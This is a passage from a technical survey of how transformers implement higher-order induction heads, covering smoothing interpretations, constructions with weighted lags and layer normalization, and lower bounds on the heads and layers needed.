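| 5 | 1.3% | under 0.1% | 98.7% | under 0.1% |

At $\beta=0$ the model uses only token frequencies, and at $\beta=5$ it is close to the conditional 2-gram. In between, A gets extra probability from its two partial matches, one at lag 1 only and the other at lag 2 only.

Exact matches are usually rare, so $\beta$ has to be fairly large before they dominate. If tokens were independent and equally likely, exact matches would receive about half of the attention at $\beta=2.3$ with two lags and a vocabulary of five tokens. Reaching the same share would require $\beta=3.8$ with eight lags and the same vocabulary, or $\beta=11.7$ with two lags and 50,000 tokens, about the vocabulary size of a language model.

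The formula is close to Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a classical method that mixes predictions from contexts of different lengths. For $k=2$, it combines the conditional 2-gram, the conditional 1-gram and the overall token frequencies. D'Angelo and colleagues rewrite their estimator in the same form by counting each position once for every subset of its matching lags. In the example with $\beta=2$, two-lag matches get 56% of the weight, one-lag matches get 35% and token frequencies get 8%.

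The transformer differs from the classical Jelinek–Mercer method in two ways. Its weights depend on how many matches the sequence contains, whereas Jelinek–Mercer weights are fixed in advance. It also uses every subset of lags, including those with gaps, such as lag 2 without lag 1, whereas the classical method shortens the context only from the far end.

It also falls back on shorter contexts automatically. If the full context has never occurred, there are no exact matches, so partial matches receive more of the attention. Katz back-off, another classical method, does this with an explicit rule that selects the longest context that has occurred.

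### Adding counts with a start token

A beginning-of-sequence token gives the model a different way to avoid overconfidence. In the construction, the vector for this token is an equal mixture of all the ordinary tokens, and its logit is a constant $\kappa$. With $|V|$ possible tokens, attending to it adds $e^\kappa/|V|$ to the weight of every token.

Suppose $\kappa = k\beta + \ln(\alpha |V|)$ and $\beta$ grows very large. The weight of partial matches becomes negligible, and the prediction approaches

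$$P(m) = \frac{N(m) + \alpha}{N + \alpha |V|},$$

where $N$ counts exact matches and $N(m)$ counts those followed by $m$. This is add-$\alpha$ smoothing, the best possible prediction when each context has independent Dirichlet probabilities. In the example with $\alpha=1$, the start token receives four fifths of the attention and position 3 receives the rest, which gives C its optimal probability of two fifths. After 36 exact matches, the start token's share would be only 10%.

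Here the attention on the start token is useful because it determines how much the prediction relies on the counts, although researchers often think of a start token as a harmless place for unneeded attention to go.

### What the trained models learned

D'Angelo and colleagues tested these ideas on order-2 chains with five tokens. They trained each model for a million steps to predict only the last token, and measured how far its predictions were from the true transition probabilities.

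In the first task, they drew the probabilities for each context independently, so partial matches contain no information about the current context. These matches can still help, because averaging over unrelated contexts makes an overconfident prediction more even. The best $\beta$ depends on the number of tokens. Their approximate formula gives about 2.0 for 64 tokens and 4.4 for 1,024.

Without a start token, the construction with $\beta=100$ behaved like raw counting and did badly on short sequences. With $\beta$ adjusted to the sequence length, it came close to the best possible predictions, and so did the trained models, which spread their attention over exact and partial matches. With a start token, even the construction with $\beta=100$ was nearly optimal. Trained models matched it by attending to exact matches and the start token. The researchers had fixed the start token's vector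 at the equal mixture, so the models learned only how much to use it.

In the second task, contexts with the same most recent token had similar transition probabilities, so what followed A B helped predict what would follow C B. The construction, which had only two trainable parameters, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, performed about as well as the trained disentangled models and the trained standard transformers. All of them did substantially better than add-$\alpha$ smoothing with any of the fixed values tested. Add-$\alpha$ smoothing can't use data from similar contexts, so this result shows that partial matches help, but it doesn't show that transformers beat classical methods that also mix contexts.

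Training also gave lag 1 more weight than lag 2 in this task. That makes sense because a shared recent token indicates similar probabilities, while a shared older token generally doesn't. D'Angelo and colleagues have not proved that the learned weights are optimal.

The evidence that training finds the copying heads is weaker for one of the models shown. In the disentangled model trained without a start token, the first layer was initialized with sharp copying heads for lags 1 and 2. These heads were trainable, and they persisted through training, while the second layer learned the matching without being initialized to do it. This shows that the copying heads are stable under training, but not that training would discover them.

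The standard transformer is a better test of whether the circuit depends on the simplified design. It used learned token vectors of length 64, an ordinary residual stream and a multilayer perceptron. In the second task, its two first-layer heads copied sharply from lags 1 and 2, and its second-layer head attended most to full matches and less to partial ones. The disentangled model learned nearly the same pattern. D'Angelo and colleagues say they optimized all the parameters of both models, but they don't specify the starting weights. The clearest evidence for learning a lag with no initial preference is still the proof by Nichani and colleagues, which covers one lag per token.

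Symmetry helps explain why the second layer learns to match tokens. In these tasks, renaming the tokens doesn't change the distribution of sequences. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that if a disentangled model starts with no preference among tokens, gradient flow preserves this symmetry. If the copying heads are also in place throughout training, the second layer's content weights can only test whether two stored tokens are equal. Symmetry doesn't determine which stored lags the layer compares, so the model still must learn to align the two contexts.

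## How can one head per layer keep several lags apart?

A single head can read several lags and still preserve their order if it gives them suitable unequal weights. A transformer can also collect the lags over several layers, with one head in each. Either way, the number of heads per layer doesn't have to grow with the number of lags.

### Unequal weights

Suppose a head puts 4/7 of its attention on lag 1, 2/7 on lag 2 and 1/7 on lag 3, and the tokens at those lags are A, B and A. Its output then weights A by 5/7 and B by 2/7, and no other sequence of three tokens gives this result. If the head attended equally to all three lags, the sequences A B A, A A B and B A A would all give the same output, two thirds A and one third B.

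Multiplying each token's weight by 7 and writing the result in binary shows which lags the token is at. For A the result is 5, or 101 in binary, so A is at lags 1 and 3. For B it is 2, or 010, so B is at lag 2. Every whole number has only one binary form, so two different contexts can't give the same output.

To keep all contexts apart, a head must not give two different groups of lags the same total weight. Weights of 1/2, 3/10 and 1/5 are all different but don't meet this condition. The two smaller weights add up to the largest, so the contexts A B B and B A A both give half A and half B. Weights that double from one lag to the next always meet the condition, and so do weights that triple.

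The lags need not be adjacent. The same three weights work equally well for keeping tokens at lags 1, 3 and 4 apart. A head with a free bias for each lag can produce this pattern by raising the bias by ln 2 (about 0.69) from one chosen lag to the next and keeping all other biases very low. The pattern would be hard to produce with a RoPE head whose queries and keys are constant, but only because such a head can't easily skip lag 2.

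ALiBi's fixed biases come close to this scheme. In its steepest standard head, each step back multiplies the weight by 0.61, whereas doubling requires a factor of 0.5. If the current token has a weight of 1, the two tokens before it have weights of 0.61 and 0.37, which add up to about 0.97. The head's output is therefore nearly the same for some different contexts, such as A B B and B A A (current token first).

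### Turning a dot product into an equality test

Rajaraman and colleagues use unequal weights to build an order-$k$ induction head. Their Theorem 5.1 says that a transformer with three layers and one head per layer can represent the conditional $k$-gram for any $k$. The construction works as follows, with weights that triple from one lag to the next:

1. The first head reads lags 0 to $k-1$ and stores their weighted average, $u_n$, at each position $n$.
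2. The second head reads lags 1 to $k$ and stores their weighted average, $v_n$.
3. The third head compares $u$ at the end of the sequence with $v$ at every position. It attends to the positions where the two are equal and reads the tokens there.

In symbols, with $x_n$ as a vector that has a single 1 in the coordinate for the token at position $n$,

$$u_n = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} 3^{i}\,x_{n-i}, \qquad v_n = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{k} 3^{i-1}\,x_{n-i}, \qquad C = \frac{3^k-1}{2}.$$

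In the third step, attention compares vectors by their dot product, but a vector's dot product with itself isn't always the largest. The table shows this for the earlier example, with weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The sequence to match is A B A, whose summary is 5/7 A and 2/7 B.

| Tokens at lags 1, 2, 3 | Weight of A | Dot product | Dot product after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A A | 7/7 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
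| A A B | 6/7 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| **A B A** | 5/7 | 0.59 | **1.00** |
| A B B | 4/7 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| B A A | 3/7 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| B A B | 2/7 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| B B A | 1/7 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| B B B | 0/7 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

With the plain dot product, A A A and A A B both beat the exact match, because concentrating the weight on one token makes a vector longer. Scaling all the summaries to length 1 removes this advantage. For two vectors of length 1,

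$$\hat u \cdot \hat v = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat u - \hat v\|^2,$$

so the dot product reaches its maximum only when the two are equal. Scaling can't make different summaries identical either. Two summaries that point in the same direction must be equal, because the weights in each of them add up to one.

Layer normalization, a standard step in transformers, can do the scaling. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. In the construction, each vector also includes a negated copy of its coordinates, so the mean is always zero and the standard deviation is proportional to the vector's length. Rajaraman and colleagues simplify the proof by moving layer normalization after the feed-forward layer, but they say the theorem also holds for the usual arrangement.

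For example, with $k=2$ and the sequence A B C B A D A B, the weights are 1/4 for the more recent token and 3/4 for the older one, so the summary of the last two tokens, A B, is 3/4 A and 1/4 B. The normalized dot product is 1 at position 3 (C), where both tokens match, 0.9 at position 7, where only the older token matches, and 0.1 at position 5, where only the more recent one does. Position 6 gets 0.6 although neither lag matches, because the same two tokens precede it in reverse order.

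If the third head multiplies these values by a large enough number, it attends only to position 3 and predicts C, as the conditional 2-gram does. With a smaller multiplier, it also attends to partial matches, but a single weighted summary gives much less control over those matches than one head per lag. The construction therefore suits exact matching better than the smoothing that D'Angelo and colleagues found in their trained models.

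### Why there is a third layer

The construction needs two summaries because an induction head's comparison is shifted by one place. With only $u$, the third head would find the summary of A B at position 2, where the first A B ends, and read B instead of the C that followed.

A single head with fixed lags reads the same lags at every position, so it can't produce $u$ at the end of the sequence and $v$ everywhere else. The second layer provides the other summary.

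This also makes gaps in the lag set easy to handle. For {1,3,4}, the second head reads lags 1, 3 and 4, and the first reads lags 0, 2 and 3. With one head per lag, the same task needed a fourth head to read lag 2. Rajaraman and colleagues prove the theorem only for contiguous lags, but extending it to sets with gaps requires only different biases in the first two layers.

### The price in precision

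The construction saves space. According to the proof, the vectors need a length of $6S+3$ for $S$ possible tokens, not counting the copies with the opposite sign. With ten possible tokens, that is 63 numbers, no matter how many lags there are. Giving each lag its own head takes 109 numbers for eight lags. But the model has to store more information in each number.

Two contexts are hardest to tell apart when one consists of a single repeated token and the other differs from it only at the lag with the lightest weight, $w$. The normalized dot product of their summaries is

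$$\frac{1-w}{\sqrt{(1-w)^2+w^2}} \approx 1 - \frac{w^2}{2}.$$

The table shows how much the last head has to scale the dot product to give an exact match a logit advantage of 10 in this case.

| Lags | Lightest weight, doubling | Multiplier, doubling | Lightest weight, tripling | Multiplier, tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 95 | 1/4 | 195 |
| 4 | 1/15 | 3,900 | 1/40 | 30,000 |
| 8 | 1/255 | 1.3 million | 1/3,280 | 215 million |
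| 16 | 1/65,535 | 86 billion | 1/21.5 million | 9 quadrillion |

With one head per lag, setting every $\beta$ to 10 gives the same advantage for any number of lags.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the normalized summaries of different contexts are at least $3^{-k}$ apart. They estimate that the number of bits per parameter has to grow like $\log T + k$ for sequences of length $T$, whereas $\log T$ is enough with one head per lag. At an extra bit or so per lag, the requirement soon exceeds the precision of common number formats. In bfloat16, which keeps 8 significant bits, the dot product in the hardest case rounds to exactly 1 once there are five lags, even with doubling. Hardware often calculates attention logits more precisely, which helps, but the queries and keys may still contain rounding errors.

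A smaller multiplier mostly removes the effect of differences at the lags with the lightest weights, so the least informative lag should have the lightest weight. In text, that would usually be the oldest lag. The proof instead gives the lightest weight to the most recent token, which makes no difference if precision is unlimited. The three-layer construction works in either order.

### Doubling the window at each layer

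Rajaraman and colleagues also describe a construction that keeps every token in its own block and needs no layer normalization or feed-forward layers. It has one head per layer and relies on depth. The first head copies the token at lag 1, so each position now holds two tokens. The second head copies everything stored two places back, which adds lags 2 and 3. The third does the same at lag 4:

| Layer | Distance the head copies from | Lags stored afterward |
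|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 to 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 to 15 |

In the proof, each head splits its attention equally between the current position and the earlier one, so it copies a mixture of the two. That mixture is the same for A B and B A, but the model can distinguish them because it also keeps a separate copy of what the current position held before. After the first layer, for example, it has $x_n$ and $x_n + x_{n-1}$, and a later layer can subtract the first from the second to recover $x_{n-1}$.

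The final layer matches contexts as usual. It needs lags 0 to $k$, which is $k+1$ tokens, and $m$ layers can collect $2^m$ tokens. The whole construction therefore takes

$$\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil + 1$$

layers. That means two layers for one lag, three for up to three lags, four for up to seven and five for up to 15.

Theorem 4.5 gives a count of only $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$ layers, which is one too few. For $k=1$, it would allow an induction head in a single layer, but the same paper's Theorem 4.1 uses two. For $k=7$, it gives three layers, which Theorem 6.3 rules out for attention-only models whose heads before the last layer depend only on position, as they do here. The proof wrongly assumes that the vectors entering the last layer already contain all the tokens, when the earlier layers have collected only half of them. Rajaraman and colleagues give the same count and argument in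 the version published at NeurIPS. The correction doesn't affect their main point that the number of layers grows only logarithmically with $k$.

Using more layers reduces the number of heads needed, but the vectors don't get smaller. For eight lags and ten tokens, they need 175 numbers, more than with eight heads in one layer. But the precision doesn't have to increase with the number of lags.

### Sums of lags

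The doubling works because distances add up across layers. If one head copies a token from lag $a$ and a later head copies the result from lag $b$, the token ends up $a+b$ places from where it started. When each layer also keeps what it already had, heads at distances $s_1, \ldots, s_m$ collect every lag of the form

$$\ell = \sum_{r \in R} s_r, \qquad R \subseteq \{1,\ldots,m\}.$$

With one head per layer, each lag the model can gather is a sum of some of the heads' distances, with 0 for using none of them. Distances 1, 2 and 4 give every lag from 0 to 7, but other distances can leave gaps. For example, distances 1 and 3 give lags 0, 1, 3 and 4. Two layers are therefore enough to gather the lag set {1,3,4}, because lag 4 is 1 plus 3 and doesn't need its own head.

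If the model predicts at the last token, the query also needs lag 2. A third head at distance 2 supplies it, which brings the total to four layers, including the matching layer. Three layers are enough if the sequence ends with a blank position, as in *Unveiling Induction Heads*.

The number of layers therefore depends on how the lags add up rather than on how far back they go. The lag set {1,101} needs heads at distances 1 and 100, which collect lags 0, 1, 100 and 101. These are exactly the lags that the keys and the query need, so the model has three layers in total, whereas covering every lag from 1 to 101 would take eight. A set whose lags are not sums of one another may need almost one layer per lag. Heads may also collect lags that the task doesn't use, but these have their own blocks, so the matching head can ignore them.

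Large language models probably don't double their window in this way. Doubling would require sharp heads at lags 2 and 4, which Cheng and colleagues didn't find in the three models they studied. A chain of previous-token heads reaches only one token further with each layer, so lag 3 takes three layers instead of two, but a model with dozens of layers has enough layers for that.

### Replacing a layer with feed-forward computation

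In the three-layer construction with unequal weights, the second head reads only the original tokens, so it doesn't need the first head's output. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) therefore puts both heads in the first layer, which reduces the construction to two layers. The paper's main theorem is that two layers with one head each can represent the conditional $k$-gram for any $k$, so the second head isn't needed either.

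The remaining first-layer head reads lags 1 to $k$ and produces $v_n$. The model still needs $u_n$, which covers the same tokens except that it includes the current one and leaves out the oldest. It can calculate $u_n$ by sliding the window forward one place:

$$u_n = 3v_n + \frac{1}{C}\,x_n - \frac{3^k}{C}\,x_{n-k}.$$

Multiplying by 3 gives each token the weight it should have one place later. The current token, $x_n$, is already in the vector. The oldest token, $x_{n-k}$, is harder to handle because the model has it only as part of the weighted average $v_n$.

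The feed-forward layers extract the oldest token with a threshold. Because the weights triple, the oldest token outweighs all the others combined. With three lags, it has a weight of 9/13 and the others have 3/13 and 1/13. The feed-forward layers subtract 4/13 from every token's total, so only the token at the oldest lag stays positive. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the rest, and layer normalization then scales the remaining value to 1.

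For example, suppose the current token is C and the tokens at lags 1, 2 and 3 are A, B and A:

1. The head's output $v_n$ contains A with weight 10/13 and B with weight 3/13.
2. After the subtraction and the ReLU, A has 6/13 and B has zero. Normalization turns this into 1 for A, so the oldest token is A.
3. Tripling $v_n$ gives 30/13 A and 9/13 B. Adding 1/13 C and subtracting 27/13 A leaves 3/13 A, 9/13 B and 1/13 C.

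This is the correct $u_n$, with C at lag 0, A at lag 1 and B at lag 2. The second attention layer can now compare summaries as the third layer did before.

Doubling the weights would work here too, but the oldest token would have 4/7 of the total weight against 3/7 for the others combined, and this margin shrinks with every added lag. With tripling, the margin always stays above a third. The threshold also requires the oldest token to have the largest weight, so this version can't give priority to recent tokens.

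The two layers in the theorem are attention layers. Between them, the construction has three feed-forward layers, each with its own ReLU and layer normalization, whereas an ordinary transformer has one feed-forward block with two weight matrices. A variant needs only two feed-forward layers because it normalizes the queries and keys in the second attention layer. This variant can wrongly treat some of the first $k$ positions as matches, but the effect shrinks as the sequence gets longer. So the theorem doesn't quite show that a standard two-layer transformer is enough, because the construction replaces an attention layer with additional computation at each position.

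The model is still small. Its vectors have length $6S+3$, as before, and the number of square weight matrices of that size falls from 15 to 9. The precision requirement is the same as for three layers. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, though, the formula gives vectors of about 300,000 numbers, because every token has its own coordinates. Real models use much shorter vectors in which tokens overlap, which would make the weighted sums harder to decode.

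Gaps between lags also cause more trouble than in the three-layer version. If the head reads only lags 1, 3 and 4, sliding the window forward can't produce lags 0, 2 and 3, because the head never read lag 2. One solution is to read all four lags and apply the threshold repeatedly, though this takes more feed-forward layers. Once the model has subtracted the oldest token, the next oldest outweighs the rest, so each pass recovers one more token. A blank position at the end would also avoid the problem.

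### How much of this training explains

*What One Cannot, Two Can* proves its training result only for order-1 chains. Gradient descent adjusts one number per lag in the first layer and one number that scales the logits in the second. All other weights are fixed at suitable values, and the proof assumes the feed-forward part already works. This assumption is harmless for one lag, because $u_n$ is the current token.

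The argument closely follows the one by Nichani and colleagues, but applies to a different architecture. Training adjusts the numbers for the lags first, without layer normalization, then restores the normalization and adjusts the scale. The first head again learns to attend to the previous token, and the final loss exceeds the best possible loss by at most about

$$\frac{\log T}{T^{c\gamma}},$$

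where $c$ is a constant and $\gamma$ sets a minimum for the transition probabilities. The bound shrinks slowly if some transitions are very rare. The proof doesn't explain how a head would learn unequal weights or how the feed-forward layers would learn the threshold, because a single lag requires neither.

A two-layer, one-head transformer trained on random order-3 chains provides some evidence for higher orders. In the first layer, attention increased from lag 1 to lag 3 and was nearly zero beyond that. The second layer attended mostly to positions that followed a matching context. Both patterns fit the construction, including the unusual feature that the oldest of the three tokens gets the most attention. But increasing weights don't guarantee that every context has a different summary, as the example with 1/5, 3/10 and 1/2 shows. The attention maps also don't show whether the feed-forward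 part isolates the oldest token or recovers the order in some other way.

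## How few heads and layers are enough?

Two attention layers with one head each can match contexts of any length if the model also uses layer normalization and feed-forward layers. One layer can't do this unless the model is enormous. Without these non-linear parts, the number of heads or layers has to grow with the number of lags, at least if the early heads attend by position alone.

### Why one layer falls short

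Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, studied the basic induction task, in which the model has to output the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token. They proved that a one-layer transformer can do this only if

$$h\,m\,p \ge c\,n,$$

where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the vector length, $p$ the number of bits per number, $n$ the sequence length and $c$ a constant. A two-layer model needs only a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector length and about $\log n$ bits.

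The proof uses the model to pass a message between two people. Alice has a string of bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. If Alice doesn't know which one, her message must contain at least as many bits as the string. Suppose her string is 0 1 1 0 and Bob wants the third bit. Together they write a sequence in which Alice's bits (in bold) fill every second place. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a zero before each of the others:

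0 **0** 0 **1** ? **1** 0 **0** ?

The sequence ends with another question mark, so the right answer is the token that followed the first one, which is Alice's third bit.

In a one-layer model, the key and value at each position depend only on that position and its token. Alice can therefore calculate her tokens' contribution to each head without knowing Bob's tokens. She sends him her tokens' total weight before normalization and their average value vector, which takes roughly $mp$ bits per head. Bob adds the contribution of his own tokens, finishes the calculation and gets his bit. If $hmp$ were much smaller than $n$, Alice would have sent too few bits for this to work.

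The argument does not hold for two layers. After the first layer, the vectors at Alice's positions can contain information about Bob's tokens, so she can't calculate her contribution on her own.

The proof allows any calculation after attention, so the limit holds even with a huge feed-forward layer. A one-layer model can still succeed if it is large enough, for example by using one head per position to copy the whole sequence to the last position. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a similar size limit for one-layer models that check whether brackets are balanced.

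Rajaraman and colleagues prove a related limit for longer contexts. By their Theorem 6.1, a one-layer transformer with $H$ heads and vectors of length $d$ can estimate the conditional 3-gram to within $1/(3T)$, on every sequence of length $T$ over three tokens, only if

$$2pH + dp + 2 \ge \frac{T}{3}.$$

The estimate in their proof depends on only two preceding tokens, so by their definition it is the conditional 2-gram. This time Alice and Bob each have a set and want to know whether the sets overlap. The sequence consists of blocks, each with the token 2, one of Alice's bits and one of Bob's, and it ends with 2 1. The conditional 2-gram then gives the share of Alice's items that Bob also has. Deciding whether this share is zero requires at least one bit of communication per possible item. The term $2pH$ counts the attention totals that Alice and Bob exchange, and $dp$ counts the combined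 output that Alice sends.

These limits matter mainly for long sequences. With 12 heads, vectors of length 768 and 16-bit numbers, the inequality holds up to about 38,000 tokens. With one head, vectors of length 16 and 32-bit numbers, it holds up to about 1,700. But a model can satisfy the inequality and still have no practical way to solve the task. Edelman and colleagues found that a one-layer model with vectors of length 16 failed to learn order-1 chains on sequences of only 100 tokens.

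### Counting weighted sums

For deeper models, Rajaraman and colleagues prove limits only for attention-only transformers. They also assume that the attention weights in every layer before the last depend on the positions and not on the tokens. An ideal fixed-lag head meets this condition.

Under this assumption, the vectors that enter the last layer contain only fixed weighted sums of the tokens. After a first layer with $H$ heads, each position has its own token and one weighted sum from each head, which makes $H+1$ sums. In the next layer, each head averages these vectors over positions and adds a new set of $H+1$ sums, while the residual stream keeps the old set. Each layer therefore multiplies the number of sums by at most $H+1$. Before the last layer, the total is at most

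$$R = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1}(H_\ell+1),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $H_\ell$ is the number of heads in layer $\ell$. This limits the number of independent sums, not the number of positions they cover. One head in the first layer can read a hundred lags, but it still adds only one sum.

Theorem 6.5 states that the last layer can't form an order-$k$ induction head if $R \le k-2$. The proof uses only two tokens, $+1$ and $-1$, because a head that works for a larger vocabulary must also work for sequences that contain only two of its tokens. The possible contexts are then the corners of a $k$-dimensional cube.

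If we fix the context of an earlier position and vary the last $k$ tokens, the logit should be highest when these tokens match that context. But the logit is linear in these tokens and depends on them through at most $R+1$ numbers. If $R+1$ is less than $k$, the logit depends only on a projection of the cube of possible token values onto fewer than $k$ dimensions.

An ordinary cube has eight corners, but its shadow on a wall has at most six. The rest land elsewhere in the shadow or on top of another corner. A linear function can't have its only maximum at such a point. So for at least one context, some mismatch scores at least as high as the exact match.

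The table compares this limit with the constructions that copy each lag separately. It leaves out the final matching layer, which has one head.

| Layers before the last | Weighted sums | Constructions reach order | Theorem rules out orders from |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, 1 head | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| One layer, 3 heads | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| One layer, 8 heads | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| Two layers, 1 head each | 4 | 3 | 6 |
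| Two layers, 2 heads each | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| Three layers, 1 head each | 8 | 7 | 10 |

A model with two layers in total needs at least $k-2$ heads in the first layer (Theorem 6.4). The construction by D'Angelo and colleagues uses $k$, at most two more than the minimum. A model with one head per layer needs more than $1+\log_2(k-2)$ layers (Theorem 6.3).

The row with two heads in each of two layers uses an extension of the doubling scheme. The first layer copies the tokens at lags 1 and 2, so each position holds the tokens at lags 0 to 2. The second layer copies these three tokens from the positions 3 and 6 places back, which adds lags 3 to 8.

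Adding layers increases the number of sums much faster than adding heads to each layer. Twelve heads in one layer give at most 13 sums, while six heads in each of two layers give up to 49, and one head in each of twelve layers gives up to 4,096. Two layers with 32 heads each allow 1,089, so this limit hardly restricts large language models, even if we ignore their non-linear parts.

The table leaves a gap of two orders between what the constructions reach and what the theorem rules out. For two layers with one head each, a simpler argument closes it. Suppose the first head puts weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ on lags 1 and 2, where an earlier position has tokens A and B. For a given query, the part of that position's logit that comes from these tokens is

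$$w_1\,g(A) + w_2\,g(B),$$

where $g$ is the score the query gives each token. If $g(A)$ is at least as high as $g(B)$, the context A A scores at least as high as A B. Otherwise, B B scores higher. An exact match for A B can therefore never be the only winner, whatever the weights are. The same reasoning applies to more lags, so an attention-only model of this size can't form an induction head of order 2 or above if its first head attends by position alone.

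Unequal weights therefore don't help here without something non-linear, such as layer normalization.

### Do trained heads attend by position alone?

Rajaraman and colleagues tested their assumption on attention-only models. In their order-1 model, which had one head per layer, first-layer attention stayed on the previous token across 100 sequences of 128 tokens. This is good evidence for the assumption at order 1.

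The higher-order models had two first-layer heads for order 2 and three for order 3, and content influenced some heads more. The researchers suggest that the models hadn't trained long enough, since weights can keep changing after the loss seems to have settled. They expect their limits to hold approximately if the variation is small, but they haven't proved this.

These models had one first-layer head for each lag, so they could solve the task with fixed-lag heads. A model with fewer heads would benefit more from attention that depends on the tokens. The tests therefore provide little evidence about single-head models, where the limit matters most.

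The theorem also applies only to forming an order-$k$ induction head in the last layer. Rajaraman and colleagues use such a head in every construction they give, but a model might compute the conditional $k$-gram without one, and they leave open whether the same limit would then apply.

### Single-head models that learned more

Some trained models have exceeded these limits. Rajaraman and colleagues report that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer learned order-4 chains, although the theorem rules out order 4 for attention-only models of that size. With three layers, the model learned order-8 chains, the highest order they tried, although the limit rules out order 6 and above.

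The chains used only two distinct tokens, and the researchers drew the transition probabilities independently for each context. A model that ignores one of the last $k$ tokens therefore mixes evidence from unrelated contexts. The models came close to the best possible loss, averaged over three runs, so they must have used most or all of the relevant tokens. Order 8 is especially demanding because each of its 256 contexts occurs only about four times on average, even in the longest sequences the researchers list (1,024 tokens).

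These results don't contradict the theorem, because the trained models weren't attention-only. They followed GPT-2's design, with layer normalization and a feed-forward layer after each attention layer. If the weights double from one lag to the next, a single weighted sum of four binary tokens has 16 possible values, one for each context. The feed-forward layers had 64 to 256 hidden units, enough to separate these values and recover the four tokens. The next attention layer could then compare the tokens one by one, so the number of weighted sums no longer limits it.

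Edelman and colleagues tested models on order-2 Markov chains, using sequences of 200 tokens. Single-head models did no better than predicting from the previous token alone, while a model with three heads per layer came close to the best possible predictions. The researchers mention the single-head result in one sentence and leave a fuller investigation to later work.

Rajaraman and colleagues emphasize that their own models succeeded when "trained for sufficiently long". Training time could explain part of the difference. Models often plateau before they learn to use another token, so a run stopped too early would look like a permanent failure.

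But the architecture also differed, which is probably the more important reason. Edelman and colleagues trained attention-only models, and by the argument above, such a model with two layers and one position-based head can't match even two tokens exactly. More training wouldn't help unless the first head learned to attend by content. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train single-head models with and without the non-linear parts for equally long on the same chains.

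### Do the trained models use unequal weights?

The most direct evidence is the order-3 attention map in *What One Cannot, Two Can*, which has increasing weights. The map averages several sequences, so it doesn't show whether the weights changed with the tokens. The training sequences were also short, at most 64 tokens. Neither that paper nor the one by Rajaraman and colleagues shows attention maps for the single-head models that learned orders 4 and 8.

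The order-4 result indirectly suggests that the first head's weights are unequal, if its attention depends only on position. If the head attended equally to four lags whatever the tokens were, the model would confuse contexts that differ only in order, and its loss would be well above the best possible.

This conclusion may not hold, for two reasons. The head could attend by content, as some heads seemed to do at higher orders. The value vector for the same token can also differ slightly between positions, because the model adds a learned position vector to each token and normalizes the result before attention. Even equal weights could then preserve some information about order.

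The loss is even weaker evidence about the weights in the three-layer model that learned order 8. The second head can read what the first has already collected, so the two could divide the lags between them in many ways.

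## How can a model work out which of several lags matters?

The constructions so far work when the same lags matter in every sequence, so training can build those lags into the weights. In natural text, the relevant lag can change from one passage to the next, and a model has to infer it from the preceding text. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo and colleagues isolate this problem in a task where the lag is the only unknown, and give the weights of a three-layer transformer that solves it. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context*, also study dependencies that vary with context.

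### One transition matrix, several possible lags

In the Markov chain experiments described earlier, the lags stayed the same and the transition probabilities changed with every sequence. In this task, all sequences instead share one transition matrix, which the model can memorize during training. In this matrix, $P(a \to b)$ is the probability that token $b$ follows token $a$. For each sequence, the researchers draw one lag $k$ at random from a fixed set such as {1,2,3}, and each token then depends only on the token $k$ places back.

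A sequence with lag 3 consists of three separate Markov chains. Positions 1, 4, 7 and 10 form one chain, positions 2, 5 and 8 another, and positions 3, 6 and 9 the third. All three follow the same transition matrix, and none affects the others. The researchers therefore call such sequences interleaved Markov chains.

Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, and each token repeats the one it depends on with probability 0.9. The following ten tokens have lag 3:

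A A B A A B A B B A

The first three tokens are independent random draws, because every sequence starts with as many independent tokens as the largest lag in the set. From position 4 on, each token matches the one three places back, except at position 8. The model has to predict the eleventh token without being given the lag. If the lag is 1, that token depends on the A at position 10. If the lag is 2, it depends on the B at position 9, and if the lag is 3, it depends on the B at position 8.

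### The best possible prediction

The best prediction averages over the lags and weights each one by its probability given the sequence so far. Since all lags are equally likely at the start, the weight of lag $k$ is

$$w_k = \frac{\prod_{i=\hat k+1}^{T} P(x_{i-k} \to x_i)}{\sum_{m \in \mathcal{K}} \prod_{i=\hat k+1}^{T} P(x_{i-m} \to x_i)},$$

where $\mathcal{K}$ is the lag set, $\hat k$ is its largest lag and $T$ is the length of the sequence. The first $\hat k$ tokens drop out because they are equally probable under every lag. In the example, seven tokens provide evidence:

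| Lag | Tokens that match | Likelihood | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 7 | 0.000008 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 3 of 7 | 0.00007 | 0.14% |
| 3 | 6 of 7 | 0.053 | 99.8% |

The best prediction therefore gives B a probability of almost exactly 90%.

A simpler method, maximum likelihood, picks the lag with the highest likelihood and ignores the rest. The two methods agree in long sequences, where nearly all the weight ends up on one lag. In short sequences, averaging does better because it spreads the weight over several lags when there is little evidence to choose between them.

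A model could also ignore the task's special structure. A chain with lag 3 is an order-3 Markov chain, so the conditional 3-gram would eventually give the right answer, but it would need far more data. With five possible tokens, there are 125 contexts of length three, so each appears about once in a sequence of 128 tokens. With a largest lag of 5, there are 3,125 contexts. According to D'Angelo and colleagues, the amount of data this method needs is on the order of $|S|^{\hat k+1}$, where $|S|$ is the number of possible tokens. In the example, choosing among three lags took only seven tokens because the model already had the transition probabilities.

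### Layer 1: how well does each lag explain this token?

The first layer has a single head, which attends to all the candidate lags at once. Its logit for position $i$ reading from position $j$ is

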